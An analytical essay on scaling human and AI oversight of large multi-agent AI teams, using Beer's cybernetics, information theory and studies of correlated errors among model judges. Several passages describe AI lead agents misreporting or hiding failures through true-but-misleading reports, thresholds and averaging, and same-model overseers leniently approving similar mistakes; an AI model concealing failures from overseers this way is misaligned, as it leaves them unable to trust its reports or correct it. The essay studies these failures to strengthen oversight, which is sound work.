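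The load on each overseer depends on how much the level below passes up. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents raises ten matters a day, such as an error it can't fix or a request for access to a database. A local overseer with ten agents then receives 100 a day. If every overseer passes on a share r of what it receives, and each higher-level overseer supervises b overseers, the load per overseer is multiplied by rb at each level.

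| Level | Overseers | Matters a day for each, r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Top | 1 | 25 | 100 | 225 |

With a span of ten, the load stays bounded as the team grows only if overseers pass on no more than a tenth of what they receive. At 15%, the top level's load still grows much more slowly than the team, rising by half for each tenfold increase in agents. With a million agents, it would be about 759 matters a day, which is too many for one person to consider properly but a small fraction of the ten million the agents would raise.

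However, a bounded load does not show that overseers passed on the right matters. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 matters that the team raises each day are serious. Overseers who always recognise the serious ones can include all 20 among the 25 that reach the top. Overseers who pass on 5% at random give the top the same workload, about 25 matters a day, but a serious one arrives only about once in twenty days.

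### Disturbances that belong to no unit

Fletcher and Khan's argument for local autonomy shows that a centre can't absorb all the variety, but not that the units can. Many disturbances arise between units. In a nested design, a clash between two agents goes to the lowest overseer responsible for both.

A team of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs of agents. Only 4,500 of these pairs share a local overseer, and another 45,000 share a middle-level one. The remaining 450,000 pairs, about 90%, share only the top overseer. If every pair were equally likely to clash, about nine in ten clashes would go straight to that overseer. *The CASE Framework* warns more generally that interactions can grow with the square of the number of agents.

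A defender of the design can rightly answer that pairs are not equally likely to clash, because a sensible designer puts agents that work on the same thing in the same group. But the difference would have to be very large for every overseer to face the same number of clashes. Each local overseer is responsible for 45 pairs, each middle-level overseer for 4,500 and the top overseer for 450,000, so two agents in the same group would have to clash 10,000 times as often as two who share only the top overseer. Each further level multiplies that ratio by 100.

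Software that divides into products with separate code might come close, since agents that never touch the same file seldom collide. Work in which all the agents edit one database or develop one proof probably won't. There, the top level stays free only if shared rules settle most clashes without an overseer, as the clinic team's queue for code changes does. Much of what the argument expects from self-governing units therefore depends on System Two.

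A unit can also clear its problems by handing them to someone else. Suppose the payments subteam starts cancelling any appointment whose card payment fails. Its list of unpaid bookings shrinks, and its own records show that it has absorbed the disturbance, but the receptionists then have to deal with patients who turn up for cancelled appointments. An overseer can measure what a unit actually absorbs only by looking at the effects on neighbouring units and on the people it serves.

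### Bad days and extra levels

The share r will vary. Overseers pass up more matters when they meet something new, and a fault shared by many units can raise r everywhere at once. If overseers pass up half of all matters on a bad day, the loads in the table become 100, 500 and 2,500. *The CASE Framework* rightly requires oversight capacity to cover the peak, because the average load over quiet weeks is a poor predictor of the load on the day when oversight matters most.

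The obvious remedy is to narrow the span. Each overseer's load stays bounded as long as the span b is less than 1/r, where r is the share of matters an overseer passes up. Overseers who pass up 15% can therefore have a span of six. Four levels of overseers can then cover 1,296 agents, with loads per overseer of 60, 54, 49 and 44 matters a day from the bottom level to the top. This takes 259 overseers, or one for every five agents.

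Beer met a version of this problem in 1971, when he was planning the regulation of Chile's nationalised industry and there seemed to be too many sectors for one level to contain. Four branches soon emerged (heavy industry, light industry, consumer industry and material supplies), which added a level between the sectors and the top. Beer thought the decision to create them was probably political, but also sound cybernetics.

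However, extra levels delay news on its way to the top. If each level spends ten minutes on a matter before passing it on, the news takes twenty minutes to reach the top of the three-level team and thirty to reach the top of the four-level one. Such lags violate Beer's fourth principle of organisation, which requires the balance of varieties to hold continuously. An alarm that bypasses the levels can make up for the delay, but only for dangers that someone thought to set an alarm for.

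An overseer can also lower r by raising the threshold for passing things on, so a small remainder is the easiest of the four premises to satisfy and the weakest evidence that the design is working.

### Overseers who need overseeing

Critics told Beer that his model could not treat people as parts of a system because people have free will. Beer replied that people are already constrained by their upbringing and the roles they accept, and that the model describes how an element functions, whatever that element is. The reply is fair, but the model does not cover the third premise. A lead agent can have all five functions and still be incompetent, or put its subteam's schedule ahead of the clinics' interests. Its competence and priorities have to come from its training, instructions and permissions, which take the place of a person's upbringing and role.

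There are good reasons to doubt that they will always come. A lead agent that runs on the same language model as its subteam may miss the same errors. A lead whose instructions stress deadlines may keep settling problems in ways that protect the deadline. Some overseers may also lack the means to oversee. Fletcher and Khan ask at which levels of a nested system these capacities are real and at which they are "only simulated". An agent labelled a supervisor in its instructions, but unable to read its subteam's logs or stop the subteam's work, would be a simulated overseer that still counted towards the 111.

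Beer's concept of autonomy allowed for interference from above. By the law of cohesion, connecting two levels always takes some variety away from the lower one. So the design allows a coordinating agent to restrict what a lead may do or inspect the work of the lead's subteam. *The CASE Framework* adds that companies should measure the overseers too, for example by recording how quickly they answer escalations and how they perform in drills, because an unchecked overseer can fail without anyone noticing.

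Checking overseers adds to the load, but part of that checking scales well. If every overseer audits one of the ten units directly below it each day, each unit is audited about every ten days, however large the team becomes. Suppose a person at the top also inspects one randomly chosen agent a day, and each inspection reveals any fault the agent has. A fault shared by a tenth of the agents takes ten days to find on average, whether the team has 1,000 agents or 10,000. A fault in only one agent takes an average of 1,000 days to find in the smaller team and 10,000 in the larger one. Random inspection from the top can therefore expose a widespread failure of local oversight, but it offers almost no protection against a single bad lead.

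### What a report can carry

Even honest and capable local overseers may have nothing useful to pass on. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes a company in which one agent may read a room of confidential documents about a deal, and another may send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and a breach occurs only if a message contains information from the documents. Each agent's overseer can truthfully report that its agent broke no rule. If the logs list only actions, times and permissions, even somebody at the top who reads both in full can't tell whether a breach occurred.

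According to the paper, a record can settle a question of this kind only if it both classifies the events and records how they are related. In this case, it must show that the documents are confidential, that the trading desk is not allowed to see them, and that the message drew on them. Lengthening a log that lacks either the classification or the relation should add less and less. The paper proposes an experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer such questions from three kinds of record, but it reports no results. The point about this example holds without an experiment, though, because a history with a leak and one without could produce identical logs.

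Beer had made a more general point in 1989, when he warned that "high-variety channels cannot enhance low-variety inputs". A fast connection and a detailed dashboard can't restore what a lead agent left out of its report. He allowed an exception for short inputs that the receiver can unpack. For example, a map reference is a few digits long but leads to everything at that spot, and a personal file works similarly. An instruction to cut all costs by 10% can't be unpacked, because it contains nothing about which costs to cut.

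This exception is the best defence of the fourth premise. A report doesn't have to contain everything that matters if it includes references to the rest. The packets in *The CASE Framework* link to the full record, so a person can usually read three lines, but can read several thousand when something looks odd.

The defence works only if someone is suspicious enough to follow the link, and a packet that describes a serious deviation as minor gives them no reason to be. The linked record must also contain the relevant relation, so a designer must have foreseen that it would matter. The company with the deal room can track which messages draw on confidential files because its lawyers know about that risk, but it will probably not be tracking a connection that nobody has yet thought of as dangerous. Even a record with all the right categories can be false, as the paper on runtime records points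 out.

### Two inequalities

A calculation that showed whether oversight was sufficient would spare an organisation much of this judgement. *The CASE Framework* proposes two. The first requires that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains for someone who knows what the overseer did.

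No overseer can fail this requirement. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so the right-hand side also equals H(O) − H(O|A). For discrete variables H(O|A) is never negative, so the right-hand side cannot exceed H(O). An overseer who approves everything without looking has H(O) = 0. Those decisions reveal nothing about the agents, so H(A|O) equals H(A), and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin also passes, with 1 ≥ 0. The formula therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

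The inequality becomes a real test if someone sets the tolerable uncertainty in advance. Suppose the relevant behaviour has 6 bits of entropy and the organisation can accept 3 bits of remaining uncertainty. The overseer then needs at least 3 bits of variety, so one who can only approve or refuse has too little. The version of Ashby's law in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* allows a similar test because it treats the variety of the outcome as a separate quantity. An organisation can set a limit on that quantity and find that its regulator has too little variety, although the calculation must still allow for disturbances that share a remedy.

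The second inequality in *The CASE Framework* is

V_human × G ≥ V_agents,

where V stands for variety and G for the gain that an organisation gets from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and AI assistants. The paper would have companies calculate both sides for every team of people and agents, at peak variety, and refuse to deploy the agents if the inequality does not hold. It also has G rise over time as the number of agents rises.

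Unlike the first inequality, this one can fail, but only if G is measured independently. A company that infers from a month without incidents that its gain is high enough has assumed the inequality holds without testing it. The required G also depends heavily on the units. The ten agents in the earlier example have about a million joint states, and their overseer has two responses. If V counts states, G must be at least 524,288, and an eleventh agent quadruples it. If V is measured in bits, G must be at least 20, and an eleventh agent raises it to 22. The paper concedes that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in production.

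Reduced workload is a bad measure of G, because a filter that deleted every alert would eliminate the workload. Monitoring tools also take up attention. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* notes that an agent with a very large range of internal states and outputs must spend some of its capacity choosing among them, and a person with twelve monitoring tools has much the same problem.

A better measure comes from drills the paper recommends, in which engineers shut down agents or feed them corrupted results to see whether the safeguards respond. For the clinic software, the engineers could plant twenty faults across the subteams during the busiest hour of the week, without warning the leads, and count how many reach someone who makes the right response in time. If eighteen do, the engineers have learned how well their oversight handles the kinds of fault they planted, which they could not have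 learned from any estimate of V.

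## Failures that spread across units

Some faults affect every unit, but only slightly. An agent team can have many overseers, each with enough responses for its own unit, and still be unable to detect such a fault or stop all its units together. Ashby's law is about total variety, so it doesn't capture this weakness. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends the law to cover it by requiring a system to have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale.

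### Complexity at each scale

Complexity here means variety measured as entropy. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines the scale of a behaviour as the number of components engaged in it. *Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives the example of a muscle. One fibre contracting alone hardly moves a limb. Many fibres contracting together can move it, but they cannot do anything else at the same time.

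A complexity profile lists how much complexity a system has at each scale. To draw one up, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam divide the system step by step, first into two parts, then three, until every component stands alone. At each step they add up the entropies of the parts. If S(n) is the total for n parts and S(0) is zero, the complexity at scale n is

C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1).

At scale 1, this is the entropy of the whole system. At each larger scale, it is the information shared by the two newly separated parts, because the total now counts that information twice. Adding the values at all scales cancels everything except the last total, the sum of the entropies of the single components. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call this the sum rule.

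Their simplest example has two rooms, each with a thermostat that is either on or off. Suppose each is on half the time, so it has one bit of entropy.

| Thermostats | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Always in the same state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

If the rooms need heat at unrelated times, their needs have the profile in the first row, and thermostats that always switch together fall short at scale 1. If the rooms always need heat at the same time, their needs have the profile in the second row. Independent thermostats then satisfy Ashby's law, with 2 bits overall against the rooms' 1. But they have 0 bits at scale 2, where the rooms have 1, so they will sometimes heat one room and leave the other cold.

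Regional policy can fail in the same two ways. A national education policy can't suit towns with different needs. But it would be just as ineffective for each city to set its own trade policy, or to act alone in regulating a company that operates in many cities.

The sum rule implies a tradeoff between independence and coordination. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a leader with two subordinates, each of whom has two more, and give each of the seven people three units of complexity. If everyone copies the leader, the group has a complexity of 3 at every scale from 1 to 7. If all seven act independently, it has 21 at scale 1 and none at any larger scale. If each person shares one unit with the whole group and controls the other two independently, it has 15 at scale 1 and 1 at each of the other six scales. The sum across scales is always 21, so units that use their whole range of behaviour on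 local problems have none left for acting together.

How much this matters depends on how often units need to act together. Suppose the agents in a team work independently but all stop on one day in a thousand. The shared stop has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so it uses up almost none of the total. A shared data format that shapes every day's work uses up far more. A team can therefore give its units much freedom and still keep an emergency stop, though knowing when to use the stop is a harder problem.

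The multi-scale law sets a necessary but not sufficient condition, and it doesn't cover what causes units to act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that two unconnected thermostats can act in step because both rooms get cold at the same time. Self-governing units can likewise respond to a shared disturbance without instructions from above, provided each of them can detect it. All three subteams in the clinic team would notice if their shared server went down, but they might not notice a small rise in errors.

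### A rise in errors that no unit can detect

Suppose 50 units each take 1,000 actions a day, and 1.0% of these actions are errors. A fault in a tool they all use raises the rate to 1.3%, so the average unit now makes 13 errors a day instead of 10. A unit without the fault makes 13 or more errors about one day in five, so its overseer has no reason to act on that count.

The whole team now makes 650 errors a day instead of 500. If errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 22, so the rise is nearly seven standard deviations. Norman and Bar-Yam note that the independent behaviour of many parts averages out at larger scales. Pooling therefore works here, because the chance variations largely cancel while the shared rise remains.

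A top level that receives only exceptions will probably miss a failure spread across units. If local overseers report only days with 25 or more errors, the top level gets no report on about nine in ten of the bad days. A threshold of 20 would produce about two reports a day instead of the usual one every six days, but each would look like a bad day in a single unit. A local overseer who kept a running total would need about ten days to see a rise of three standard deviations, and the team would have made 1,500 extra errors by then. Someone with the pooled counts could see it in about five hours. Pooling takes little of the top level's attention, because each unit only has to send one number a day, including on days when nothing seems wrong.

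However, a total for the whole team can hide faults that affect only some units. The table gives the daily rise for three faults, in standard deviations.

| Fault | One affected unit | All affected units pooled | All 50 units pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 units rise to 1.3% | 1.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Ten units rise to 1.3% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| One unit rises to 5% | 12.7 | 12.7 | 1.8 |

A local overseer would catch the fault in the last row at once, while somebody who saw only the team's total would probably miss it, which is a good argument for nesting. The fault in the middle row is harder to catch this way, because the ten units may share something that the organisation chart does not show, such as a software library. If they are spread over five branches of ten units, two in each, every branch total rises by only 0.6 standard deviations. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that their law holds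 however one divides a system, as long as one divides its environment in the same way, and they conclude that divisions within the system must match those in the environment. In practice, somebody has to pool the error counts by library, model version and anything else that units share, as well as by branch.

### Units and overseers built on the same model

Agents that run on the same language model share its flaws, so their errors may not be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which n sources with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the daily counts of the 50 units have a correlation of 0.02, the units are equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the rise is still 4.8 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to fewer than five,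 and the rise shrinks to about two standard deviations, which a busy overseer might well ignore.

Researchers have mostly measured correlation between models that answer the same questions, not between units that do different work. Their results apply more directly to overseers, because several overseers may check the same work. If they all miss an error, nobody counts it.

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli also grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, to see how much of the panel's shortfall in accuracy came from items that are hard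 for everyone. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Finer groups explained more, but left about two-thirds or more unexplained on every dataset.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the study's 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

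It is less clear whether overseers from different developers would be more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found almost no difference when leading models judged which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different developers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

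Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six leading models alone, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An independent overseer therefore also needs to be reasonably accurate to be useful.

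People's errors are correlated too, though probably less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The managers and foremen in Beer's organisations therefore brought some diversity of judgement, but the designer of an agent team has to add that diversity deliberately.

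Models also judge more leniently when the model they are judging is similar to them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A lead agent that runs on the same model as its subteam is therefore likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

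### How one unit's error becomes another's

Agents often build on each other's work, so a missed error can cause more errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. When earlier code had passed the researchers' hidden tests, the agents built on it nearly as successfully as on human code, so most of the extra failures came from mistakes that nobody caught.

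The agents were poor at catching these mistakes in review. Seven of the ten accepted 77% to 95% of wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct code. An outside check helped more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair attempt, which raised the share of completed chains to 59%.

Changing the reviewer's model may also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so that model may just have been the better reviewer. Song also had to discard one set of records because its origin was uncertain. *Reviewer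 Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family.

*The CASE Framework* describes how far errors spread with a branching factor k, the average number of further errors that each error triggers. If k is below 1, an initial error leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) errors on average, for example ten when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the errors can keep multiplying. An overseer who catches half of all errors before they spread reduces a k of 1.5 to 0.75, so the errors eventually die out. An overseer who shares the agents' blind spots and catches only a fifth reduces it to 1.2, which is still high enough for errors to keep multiplying.

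In a hypothetical case from the same paper, one agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this in shared memory. Other agents read the entry and start locking accounts. People then receive thousands of tickets that each look plausible, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy.

### When more levels can make up for weak overseers

If overseers miss too much, an organisation can add another level to check what they let through. Arvid Aulin gave this idea a theoretical basis by extending Ashby's theory in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1979), published under his earlier surname, Aulin-Ahmavaara. Under this law, as Joslyn (1993) quotes it in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, the weaker and more uncertain the available regulators are, the more hierarchy an organisation needs for the same result. Aulin added that hierarchy can make up for weak regulators only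 "to a certain extent".

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains why the law should hold. Each level of control removes only some of the variation, and the next level works on what remains. If every overseer catches 80% of the errors that reach it, 4% get past two levels and about 0.03% get past five. If every overseer catches only half, it takes ten levels to get the share below 0.1%.

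These figures assume that each level catches the errors its predecessors missed as reliably as it catches errors in general, which may not hold for overseers built on the same model. Two overseers that each miss 20% of errors would together let through 4% if their misses were independent, but 13% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56, the average Hossain and colleagues measured for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If 5% of errors are of a kind that no overseer built on the shared model can recognise, at least 5% will get through however many levels there are.

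Extra levels also expose reports and orders to more noise and delay, so Principia Cybernetica Web recommends making a single level as strong as possible before adding another. According to van der Zouwen (1983), in *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy*, Aulin similarly held that the more a society produces per head, the less hierarchy it needs. By analogy, better AI overseers should need fewer levels. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better overseers may also be less useful as checks on one another.

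Some safeguards work even when nobody recognises the error. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) credits Aulin with extending Ashby's law to include a term for buffering, which damps every disturbance of a given type without anyone choosing a response. In the clinic software, a daily limit on refunds would cap the losses from faulty refund code, even if no overseer running on the team's model could recognise the fault.

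### Whether Beer's higher systems can handle what units share

Beer never expected self-governing units to handle shared faults alone. In his model, Systems Two, Three and Four exist for matters that units have in common. These systems can handle shared faults, but they need information that units do not normally report upward as exceptions, and checks that do not fail in the same way as the units.

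System Two provides complexity at larger scales by giving units common rules. These rules work well for clashes somebody has foreseen, but they can also spread a fault. If the clinic team's shared definition of the appointment record leaves out time zones, all three subteams may get appointment times wrong in the same way, and their work will still fit together.

System Three has the authority to stop every unit and is the natural place to pool error counts. Norman and Bar-Yam argue that hierarchy suits large, coherent events because it filters out irrelevant detail on the way up and lets one decision direct many agents. With the 50 units, however, the filter also removes evidence of the large event, because that evidence looks like irrelevant detail in each unit. An algedonic alarm set at 570 errors a day for the whole team would almost certainly sound on the first bad day, whereas alarms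 set at 25 errors a day for each unit usually would not. Both alarms use the same counts, so detecting the fault depends on whether the designer adds them up across the team or only within each unit.

Audits can't replace those counts. To distinguish an error rate of 1.3% from one of 1.0% by three standard deviations, an auditor would have to inspect about 9,900 randomly chosen actions, which is too many for sporadic audits. Audits are much better at finding widespread errors that the units don't count. The auditor still has to recognise such errors, which is a reason to use a person, a program that runs tests, or a model known to make different mistakes from the units. The auditor should also report what is wrong. For two of the models that Cuadron and Gupta tested, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejecting the work without saying why.

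System Four can watch for likely causes of errors instead of waiting for the errors. A new version of the language model is a change in the team's environment that may affect every unit on the same day. Suppose the team first gives the new version to five of the 50 units, and it raises their error rate to 1.3%. Those five will make about 45 extra errors in three days, which is 3.7 standard deviations above their normal count, while the other 45 units still run the old version.

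## How failures disappear from reports on the way up

In the 50-unit example, every local overseer was honest, but almost no information about a team-wide fault reached the top level because each unit's daily count stayed under the reporting threshold. Attenuation can also hide a failure when the report has no category for it, when averaging cancels it out, or when someone has a reason not to pass it on. All four could happen in the clinic team, and they need different remedies.

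The reminders subteam reports how many messages it sent, how many failed and what they cost. After a change to the contact list, some reminders go to patients' former partners. The phone network delivers them, so they count as successes, and no column in the report would show the mistake. Beer thought this kind of loss more serious than deliberate simplification. People who simplify can remember what they left out, but they may not know about something they never recognised.

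Averaging or adding up figures can hide a failure that the team does measure. Suppose a fault in the payment code overcharges 200 patients by £10 each and undercharges another 200 by the same amount. The day's takings still match the bookings. Beer's example was a factory that adds up the output of its three shifts, after which nobody can work out each shift's output from the total. He accepted losing that detail in exchange for having only a third as much data to handle, as long as managers chose to do this deliberately and remembered that they had.

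A reporting threshold can also hide failures when it applies to single events rather than daily counts. If the refund group has to tell its lead only about losses above £100, a fault that loses £3 on each of 2,000 invoices costs £6,000 without being reported. A running total would reveal this loss, but not the errors affecting the overcharged patients, because those add up to zero.

Someone with a reason to hide a failure can do so without lying. The calendar lead has instructions to finish a release by Friday, and on Thursday the tests show that the software occasionally loses a booking. The lead reports that the release is complete, "with minor intermittent test failures". The report is true and gives the coordinating agent no obvious reason to ask more. Agents do sometimes misreport their work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research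 on agents whose reports conceal failures. A lead with a motive can also use the other three ways of hiding a failure, by filing it under "other", averaging over a flattering period, or splitting a loss into parts that each fall below the threshold.

### What a better analyst cannot recover

As the tests of AI judges suggested, putting a more capable analyst at the top helps little if the reports are poor. Information theory explains why. Let X be what happened in a subteam, Y the lead's report and Z a summary that the coordinating agent writes from the report alone. With I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, the data-processing inequality is

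I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

To prove it, split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The summary Z adds nothing about X for someone who already has the report Y, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

For example, suppose each of the three groups in the payments subteam is equally likely to be working or failing, independently of the others. Their joint state has 3 bits of entropy. The lead's report of how many groups are failing carries 1.81 bits, and a summary that gives only whether any group is failing carries 0.54. No analysis of that summary can reveal which groups have failed. Even the lead's report carries only 0.31 bits about whether the refund group is failing, so a report can contain a lot of information but little that helps with the decision at hand.

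The inequality assumes that the coordinating agent learns about the subteam only through the lead. If it also reads patients' complaints, it may know more than the lead reported. Audits and alarms help because they also bypass the lead.

Summaries are still useful, because the inequality concerns only what a message contains, not how much of it a busy person can take in. An engineer with five minutes will learn more from a good one-page summary than from 3,000 lines of log. A summary loses nothing important if its writer correctly guesses what the decision will depend on.

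### Control loss across levels

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) used losses of this kind to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Williamson defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every step, an organisation with n levels achieves a fraction α^(n − 1) of what the top level intends. With α at 0.9, a team of 1,000 working agents under three levels of overseers achieves 73%, and a team of 10,000 under four levels achieves 66%.

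The argument rests partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) recount in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Bartlett had people retell a passage or redraw a picture, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen redrawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat. People often believed they had kept everything important. Williamson added a second loss, caused by limited attention. A fully occupied executive who takes on a new division can learn about it only by accepting less detail about the old ones. Both losses occur even when everyone shares the executive's goals, and Williamson expected conflicting goals to make them worse.

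The model assumes that losses accumulate from level to level and that nothing systematically corrects them. The economists Marris and Mueller disputed this, arguing that effective monitoring could reduce the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn rejected their argument because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. By the data-processing inequality, this is correct for a manager who has only the copy, but a manager who inspects the operation directly isn't limited to it.

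Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also go further than Williamson. They simulated how the quality of communication between levels changes over time, and concluded that every organisation, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They call an organisation uncontrollable when superiors have too little relevant information to diagnose what is wrong, and so cannot put it right. Their conclusion depends on the equation they chose for the simulation, so it is weak evidence that every organisation must end this way. The problem they describe is still plausible, because the missing information may include what the organisation needs to notice that anything is missing.

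Data on real firms give only indirect support. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, analysed 784 large US manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale reduced their growth and profitability. Williamson's model predicts this, but the study compared firms and did not track messages from one level to the next.

Unlike Bartlett's volunteers, agents can forward a file through any number of levels without changing a character. They lose information the way his volunteers did only when they rewrite what they received. However, exact copying doesn't reduce the amount a coordinating agent has to read. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites a rule from the economist Anthony Downs that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. A coordinating agent that receives full logs therefore has to oversee fewer subteams or read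 less of each log.

### When the messenger has something to lose

In the 1960s, Downs and Gordon Tullock both developed theories about officials who gain by altering what they pass on. Tullock had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service. Coyne summarises his reasoning in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*. A government office has no profits by which to judge its staff, so they advance by pleasing their superiors. Messages also become garbled with each retelling, as in the children's whispering game.

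If each link in a reporting chain garbles the same share of the intact messages it receives, the share that survives shrinks exponentially, while the garbled share rises more and more slowly towards 100%. When each link garbles a tenth, the first link adds ten percentage points to the garbled share and the tenth adds about four. Removing one level therefore reduces garbling more in a short chain than in a long one. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tullock expected the amount of error to "increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message, which is not quite right under this assumption.

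Tullock proposed letting people lower down make more decisions, which shortens the chain and simplifies the messages. He recognised that superiors then have to make sure local decision-makers pursue the organisation's goals. Beer's design has the same advantage and difficulty.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, was more specific about the direction of the errors. He argued that officials distort the information they send up, and that in many common conditions these distortions accumulate rather than cancel out, leaving the people at the top with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. His theory assumes that officials act at least partly in their own interests and that information takes time and effort to obtain. It covers large organisations whose full-time staff depend on superiors for promotion and whose output has no market price. The 1964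 paper presents these ideas as hypotheses and offers no field data.

Consistent bias in one direction does different damage from random errors. If a release is ten weeks late and each of four levels reports four-fifths of the delay it hears about, the top hears of a delay of about four weeks. The top could correct for the distortion exactly if it knew the size, but it rarely does. If the team also has a rule that delays of less than five weeks need no report, the top hears nothing and has no figure to correct.

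Training could give agents a similar habit, even though they have no careers to protect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that agreeable chatbots validated users more often than other people did, and that users preferred and trusted these chatbots more. Developers who train agents on users' ratings may therefore reward reports that please the reader.

### Studies of withheld bad news

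People hold back bad news even when they are not to blame for it. In an experiment that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, students learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home about some good or bad news. The students were more likely to tell the participant which kind of news it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect.

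At work, people also fear the consequences of speaking up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Such interviews show that silence is common, but they don't measure what share of serious problems goes unreported as a result. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace came closer to measuring a rate in 2007 by surveying software project managers, who reported biasing their status reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. These are the managers' own estimates, so the true rate could be higher.

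In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected errors in the better-led units, the opposite of what she had expected. The apparent reason was that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss errors. An organisation that ranked the units by their error counts would have favoured those where staff kept quiet. Developers could make the same mistake with an agent team if they select lead agents for low numbers of reported faults.

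### Which errors a chain of command makes

Carelessness alone can lose most warnings in a long reporting chain. If each of four levels independently fails to pass on a serious fault 20% of the time, only 41% of serious faults (0.8^4) reach the top. For 95% to reach the top, each level could fail at most 1.3% of the time.

Shared blind spots can increase the average share of faults that reach the top while hiding some faults permanently. If all four levels misjudge the same 20% of faults, perhaps because they run on the same language model, the other 80% reach the top, nearly twice as many as when the levels err independently. But the misjudged 20% never arrive, however often they recur. With independent errors, a fault that recurs daily and is judged afresh each time has a 93% chance of reaching the top within five days.

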